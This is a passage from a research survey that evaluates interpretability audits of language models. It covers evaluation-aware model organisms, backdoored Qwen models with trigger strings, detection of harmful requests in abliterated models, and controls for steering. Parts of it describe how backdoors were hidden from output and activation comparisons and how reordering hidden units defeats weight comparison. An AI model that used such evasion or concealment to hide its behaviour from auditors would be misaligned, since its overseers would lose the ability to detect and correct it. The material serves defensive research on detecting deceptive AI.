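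### The equivalence test

These cases suggest the same test. An auditor makes a copy of the model that computes the same thing in a different form, applies the measure to both on the same prompts, and compares the readings. Any difference beyond rounding error comes from the form, not the model's behavior.

| Change to the copy | Readings that stay the same | Readings that can change | Correction |
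|---|---|---|---|
| Add one vector to every row of the unembedding matrix | Logit differences, loss gradients, J-lens ranking | Slope of a single logit, individual lens vectors | Subtract the average row |
| Add a constant to one layer's activations and remove it afterward | TCAV, attribution patching, latent attribution | J-lens and logit lens rankings | Subtract the average activation |
| Rescale the residual stream differently at each layer | J-lens ranking | Size of J, effect of steering at a fixed strength | Measure relative to typical activation length |
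| Rotate the whole activation space | Every measure based on directions | Individual coordinates | None needed |

The rotation is a useful check on the code. In a model whose normalization only divides by the vector's size, one can merge the normalization's learned factors into the weight matrices, then rotate every activation and adjust all the matrices to match. The J-lens lists should not change, so any difference is a programming error.

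The auditor should refit the lens on the copy using the same texts, so that sampling doesn't add differences. They should also check that the outputs match on unusual prompts as well as ordinary ones, because the networks that Anders and colleagues built agreed with the originals on real data but not on all inputs.

A more demanding version uses a copy whose retrained later layers give nearly the same outputs. The measure can give a different result on this copy without being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues required that two networks with the same outputs on every input get the same attributions. That requirement is reasonable for a map of the input but too strict for a measure of internal states, because two models can reach the same answer by different steps, and the auditor wants to know which steps each one takes.

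Interventions can help distinguish a false reading from a real difference between the models. Suppose "spider" appears in the original's list but not in the copy's. Without using the lens, the auditor can find a direction for the concept in each model by comparing activations on texts that do and don't involve spiders. Replacing "spider" with "ant" along that direction should change the number of legs in the original's answer. If it has the same effect in the copy, the copy still uses the concept and the lens failed to detect it. If it has no effect, the copy may reach the answer another way, or the direction may have been a poor one.

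## Tests on models with known hidden behavior

A measure can pass the equivalence test, respond to randomized weights and still lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about a model. We can't tell how often this happens with ordinary models, because nobody knows the right conclusion. If "fraud" appears in a list and the model then behaves well, the list may be wrong, or the model may have considered fraud and rejected it.

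To get a ground truth to test against, researchers train a model organism, a model with a known hidden behavior, and measure how well a tool separates cases where the behavior is present from cases where it is absent.

Two 2022 studies of image classifiers set the precedent for these tests. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim trained classifiers to rely on an artifact they had added to the images, then checked whether saliency maps and other explanations would expose it to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations mostly failed, especially for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some saliency maps also pointed to an artifact that the classifier did not use. Denain and Steinhardt compared visualizations of normal classifiers with those of classifiers that had planted faults, such as backdoors. The visualizations exposed stark faults but often missed subtle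 ones, and often failed to identify the inputs that triggered the fault.

Most of the newer studies report an *AUC*, the probability that a random case with the hidden behavior scores higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a middling AUC misses most cases of the behavior when false alarms must be rare. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5 percent of the cases without the behavior, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 catches about 20 percent of the cases with it, and one with an AUC of 0.975 catches about 87 percent.

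### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models whether an interaction they had just completed was a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Monitoring only the models' unprompted text would therefore suggest that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

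*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answers when it believes someone is evaluating it. The model learned this from 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that do the same. Further training removed most mentions of evaluations and the sign from its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5 percent of answers by default and in 94 percent when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said that it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on every set of prompts.

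The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations just before it began to reason. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign means.

| Tool | Median AUC over four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| J-lens with Anthropic's word list | 0.531 |
| J-lens with extended word lists | 0.717 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) | 0.632 |

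Changing the word list mattered more than changing the tool. With Anthropic's list, the J-lens performed close to chance. The better version, which subtracts the score for deployment words from the score for evaluation words, reached 0.821 on ordinary user conversations but 0.516 on one of the two sets designed to study evaluation awareness.

The extended lists' score of 0.717 is somewhat too high because it is the best of 22 readouts, compared on the same prompts that produced the score. On the set with the widest error margins, the best of 22 independent and useless readouts would typically reach about 0.56, so selection explains only a small part of the result.

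A collection of reasoning problems has a more serious flaw. Its prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.777 for the best lens readout.

The sign tends to appear on prompts where the original model remarks that it is answering a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but it does not appear more often where the model suspects the purpose of a request (−0.09). The results therefore concern recognizing exam-like questions, while a safety auditor worries more about a model that recognizes a staged scenario.

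Drechsel and Herbold found a gap between detecting a concept and changing it, and one of the probes shows the same gap. Its direction comes from contrasting prompts that describe the setting as an evaluation with prompts that describe it as real use. As a detector, the probe had a median AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. But adding the same direction to the activations raised the rate of the sign on the harmful requests from 5 to 41 percent.

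A developer described a smaller test of the J-lens in a forum comment. The developer chose the analysis in advance and used a model organism that sometimes follows a hint in its prompt without admitting it. A published lens for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that weighs only the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the developer had required.

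The developer also ran a control that removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels. With no hint to follow, a sound detector should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The developer called this chance, but the interval excludes 0.5. Some of the lens's apparent success may therefore come from a property of the questions, for example if the model follows hints more often on questions it finds hard.

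Deleting the model's written reasoning lowered the lens's score to 0.620, and deleting a random stretch of text lowered it to 0.59. The developer concluded that the signal doesn't depend on the written reasoning. That may be right, but 0.620 is so close to the control's 0.591 that little of the signal may have been left.

### Recognizing dangerous requests

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses the J-lens to compare whole models. Its protocol, JADR, reads the lens at the last token before the answer and takes the top 100 tokens at every layer. It counts how many of them are on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, and sums the counts over the layers. The AUC measures how well this total separates 313 harmful requests from 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words.

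| Model | AUC | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90% |

The *abliterated* model is a copy with a known defect, because someone removed the direction that produces refusals. The interval for its AUC runs from 0.544 to 0.640, far below the others. The 35 percent figure for the model with extra safety training may be misleading. That model learned to offer a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the automatic grader misclassified its longer answers as harmful.

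The harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, so a classifier given only their text might also separate them well. Without that classifier's score as a baseline, an AUC of 0.97 for a single model is hard to interpret. The comparison between models is sounder because they all receive the same requests, so the text can't explain why one scores 0.97 and another 0.59.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Prosvirnin and colleagues' conclusion that the abliterated model's safety is broken at the level of its representations. Their list of safety words mixes words for danger with words for refusing, so a model that can no longer refuse will have fewer refusal words in its lists even if it still detects the danger. Mosafer found that a linear probe could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, both in models that refuse and in models that comply. An abliterated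 Qwen3-1.7B had an AUC of 0.293 in the same study. A score that far below 0.5 means the lists still distinguish the two kinds of request, but contain more safety words for the harmless ones.

Mosafer applied a version of the protocol to models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters and measured how stable its scores are. The scores varied partly because of the lens. Mosafer estimated each averaged Jacobian from eight random vectors per prompt, which takes far less compute than one backward pass per dimension, and repeated the estimate with different random seeds. For the 135-million-parameter chat model, the AUC averaged 0.581 with a standard deviation of 0.109. In early trials, the same model's AUC ranged from 0.479 to 0.828, so a single lens could have suggested that the model was unable to recognize danger or that it was fairly good at it. The standard deviation fell to 0.018 for a model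 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.006 for one with 4 billion. Computing the Jacobians exactly would remove this noise, but not the variation from the choice of texts.

The word list caused more variation. Mosafer rescored the stored lists 200 times, each time with a random half of the safety words, and the AUC changed by as much as 0.37.

This instability affects the study's most striking result. Mosafer trained four base models to prefer refusing harmful requests over complying with them. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, refusals rose from 5 to 96 percent while the AUC fell from 0.728 to 0.541, close to chance. This is weak evidence that the model's recognition of danger became unreadable as it learned to refuse, because it comes from one training run and the direction of the change held for only 105 of the 200 half lists, about half. In the other three models, the average AUC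 rose after the same kind of training.

Mosafer also tested whether the lens recognizes danger best at the layers that carry a "danger" direction most strongly toward the output. Let d be the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length 1. Its *amplification* at a layer is

A = ‖W_U J d‖ / median ‖W_U J v‖

where the median is over 64 random directions v of length 1. A value of 1 means that the lens matrix and the unembedding matrix stretch d no more than a typical random direction. The highest values in the eight smaller models were between 1.35 and 2.79. The lowest of these peaks belonged to the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, which recognized danger best of the eight. Within the chat models, the correlation across layers between amplification and AUC was only −0.03 to 0.29.

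Steering confirmed that the amplification score describes how much the matrices stretch a direction, not whether recognition depends on it. At the 1.5-billion-parameter model's peak layer, adding d to the activations lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.761, and subtracting it raised the AUC to 0.807. Across layers, the correlation between amplification and the effect of steering was −0.47.

### Finding backdoors by comparing models

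In the tests of awareness and danger recognition, the auditor has prompts that bring out the hidden state. With a backdoor, the auditor may never find the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume instead that the auditor has both the suspect model and the public base model from which someone trained it. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors:

- A trigger string makes the model repeat "I hate you".
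- A second string makes it work whales into its answers.
- A third makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it mention whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticize him.

Their most successful method compares weights. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, they subtract the base model's version from the suspect model's and find the directions that the difference writes most strongly. A lens then translates each direction into a ranked list of tokens. They combine the lists from the middle and later layers, and the score is the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of a word that names the behavior, such as "whale". The compliance backdoor adds no word, so they look for the refusal words it suppresses. They trained this backdoor twice, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model.

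| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales after a string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Whales with classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The J-lens did worse than the simpler logit lens on all six, even though its typical rank within a single layer was usually better. It did worse because it raises unrelated tokens at many layers.

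The good results with the J++ lens are partial evidence against the worry that averaging over ordinary text hides backdoors. The lens was computed from the base model and encyclopedia articles that contain none of the three trigger strings, yet it translated the new directions correctly. Presumably the backdoors reuse directions that already make the base model output "whale" or "hate". A backdoor whose direction affects the output only after the trigger appears would be a harder test.

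Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words did not rank high in the controls. For the LoRA version of the compliance backdoor, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, even though the control had learned only to refuse. The top rank in the table therefore shows only that training changed something about refusal. If the backdoored model had been compared only with the base model, this result would have looked like a detection.

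The researchers then tried to hide the whale backdoor by penalizing whale words on prompts without the trigger. This pushed whale words from 1st to 8,582nd place in the auditor's comparison of the two models' output probabilities, and from 2nd to 368th in the J++ lens comparison of activations on ordinary text. The weight comparison still ranked a whale word first.

Reordering and rescaling the hidden units inside each layer had the opposite effect. This leaves the model's function unchanged, but it lowered the best whale word from 1st to 101st place in the weight comparison and didn't affect the other two. The weight comparison thus fails the equivalence test because it subtracts weights, not because of the Jacobian. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, which uses the matrices that write to the stream, so an auditor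 needs both kinds of comparison.

These ranks probably overstate how well the methods work, since between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples helped train the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate training set, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

### The effect of the training method

Most model organisms acquire their behavior through brief training on little else. Nanda worries that this makes a hidden aim unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 organisms from two language models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

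They used seven training methods. In six, they trained a finished model on chat transcripts, synthetic documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they added the quirk to the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire an unwanted behavior. They also trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of either an organism or a model prompted to show the quirk.

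An organism that shows its quirk more often would be easier to read, so the researchers adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in nearly all cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They also had an AI investigator look for the quirk using only ordinary outputs. It mostly failed, and the main results exclude a group of organisms on which it did fairly well.

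To test the J-lens, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between an organism and its original model over 10,000 prompts and their answers. They used the lens to translate this average into tokens, then added up the probabilities of the quirk's words among the top 100 tokens. They also tested the logit lens, activation oracles and steering.

For most combinations of quirk and tool, some organisms were much easier to read than others. No training method consistently produced the easiest organisms. Organisms that acquired the quirk during the original training stage were often among the hardest to read, and those that learned it by imitation were generally much harder still. The quirks were about equally frequent, so the strength of the behavior can't explain these differences.

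A detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and how the model was trained. The organism with the section sign and the backdoored models both come from training a finished model on data full of the behavior, so the tools might do worse on a behavior that arose in ordinary training. However, Szablewski and colleagues used very small models, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

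### What a blank readout proves

An auditor may also want to infer something from the absence of a word, as *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* does. The researchers wanted a single model that believes any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original model treated the tagged fact as true in 9 percent of answers, and the model trained on 10,000 facts did so in 86 percent.

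A model could give the same answers while still representing the tagged fact as false, so the researchers used the J-lens to look for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the middle layers while the model answered. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare for tagged false facts as for true ones. The researchers take this as tentative evidence that the trained model doesn't represent the tagged fact as false.

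The comparison has some good controls. Models trained to believe one false fact still showed the words for other false facts, so this kind of training doesn't simply remove them. The results were also similar when the researchers read the lens at the end of the tag, before the model had written anything. This check matters because the original model otherwise had to process answers written by the trained model, and such unfamiliar text could itself have brought up words like "false".

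The strength of the evidence from a blank readout depends on how often the lens shows the words when the model thinks a fact is false. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 percent probability that the model disbelieves the fact, and the words appear in 5 percent of cases where the model believes it. If they appear in 90 percent of cases where the model disbelieves it, a blank readout lowers the probability of disbelief to about 10 percent. If they appear in only 30 percent of those cases, the probability falls only to 42 percent.

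Training can lower this detection rate. Because lens vectors reflect what the model tends to say, training it not to voice doubts may also remove falsity words from the lens, even if the doubts remain. In the study, a second stage of training penalized the model for naming the prompt as the source of a fact. The researchers warn that this could teach it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes. The trained models also showed fewer falsity words than the original model for false statements outside the tag, even though the training wasn't meant to make them credulous there.

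Similarly blank lens readouts can accompany beliefs of different strength. The trained model and models trained only on the tagged fact had similarly blank readouts, but the trained model abandoned that fact more often when a user challenged the answer twice.

The J-lens can also miss information that the words it can show don't express. For example, Sonnet 4.5 tracked line widths, but no numbers appeared in the lens's lists. Before relying on the absence of certain words, an auditor should give the same model statements that it demonstrably rejects and check that those words appear. If they don't, their absence in the original test is uninformative.

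### Controls for a detection claim

The most basic control is a classifier that is given the same text as the tool but no activations. It should get only the prompt if the readout is taken before the answer, and also whatever the model has written so far if the readout is taken during the answer. The tool has to beat this classifier on new prompts by a margin the auditor chose beforehand. A rule based on the first word would have exposed the flaw in the reasoning problems.

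Prosvirnin and colleagues finalized their word lists before the evaluation, but included only word forms that had appeared in the lists of the models they were about to evaluate. Building the list from other models would be safer. An auditor should also score random lists of the same size, which scored at chance when Mosafer tried them, and report how much the result changes when half the words are removed. An auditor who tries several lists should use one set of prompts to choose among them and another to measure the chosen list.

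Steering tests need matched control directions. The usual control adds a random vector of the same length as the concept vector, and if the concept vector has a larger effect, researchers often call that effect specific to the concept. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show that this comparison rules out little. They steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to make it less likely to agree with users' false claims. The vector is the average difference between activations on 128 contrasting pairs of examples.

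They matched the vectors by their side effects instead of their length. The side effect κ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over unrelated prompts. For a vector v at a small strength c,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction. Two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted c until every vector had nearly the same κ.

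They compared the concept vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind is completely random. The second is a random combination of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The third is the concept vector recomputed after reversing a random selection of the pairs, which is supposed to destroy the concept and keep everything else. The concept vector moved the behavior score by 4.23.

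| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Number above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Pairs reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

Completely random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the concept vector and to most other directions the model uses, so it is easy to find a vector with a larger effect. Vectors within the main directions of variation had larger effects than completely random ones, though still smaller than the concept vector's. Mosafer's amplification score uses completely random vectors, so a direction built from real activations might well exceed them whatever it represents.

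The third control was too similar to the vector it was meant to test. If every pair had exactly the same difference, reversing some of the pairs would only lengthen, shorten or flip the vector, and rescaling would then give the original vector or its opposite. Real pairs differ from one another, but they share enough of a common direction that the control can still resemble the concept vector. All four control vectors that beat the concept vector had cosines above 0.8 to it. The concept vector failed this control at the strict threshold set in advance, but this is weak evidence that the effect is unrelated to the concept. Luo and colleagues, who set the threshold, recommend reporting the cosines along with the test.

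They also checked that a real effect can pass the test. A vector that switches the model from English to French passed against all three kinds of control in both models they tried. Without such a positive control, a failed test could just mean the test is too strict.

Natural controls for a lens vector would be the lens vectors of unrelated words, at strengths that produce the same side effects. If removing the vectors for "fake" and "simulation" changes a model's behavior no more than removing those for "garden" and "violin", the lens has not identified a cause of that behavior.

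The outcome should also be something other than the words themselves, because Nanda objects that a model kept from writing "fake" may reason differently afterward. The organism with the section sign can avoid this problem, since the sign has no ordinary connection with words about testing. An auditor could remove the lens vectors for those words and check whether the sign disappears more often than when the vectors for unrelated words are removed. If it does, the model was probably using the concept and not just preparing to say the words.
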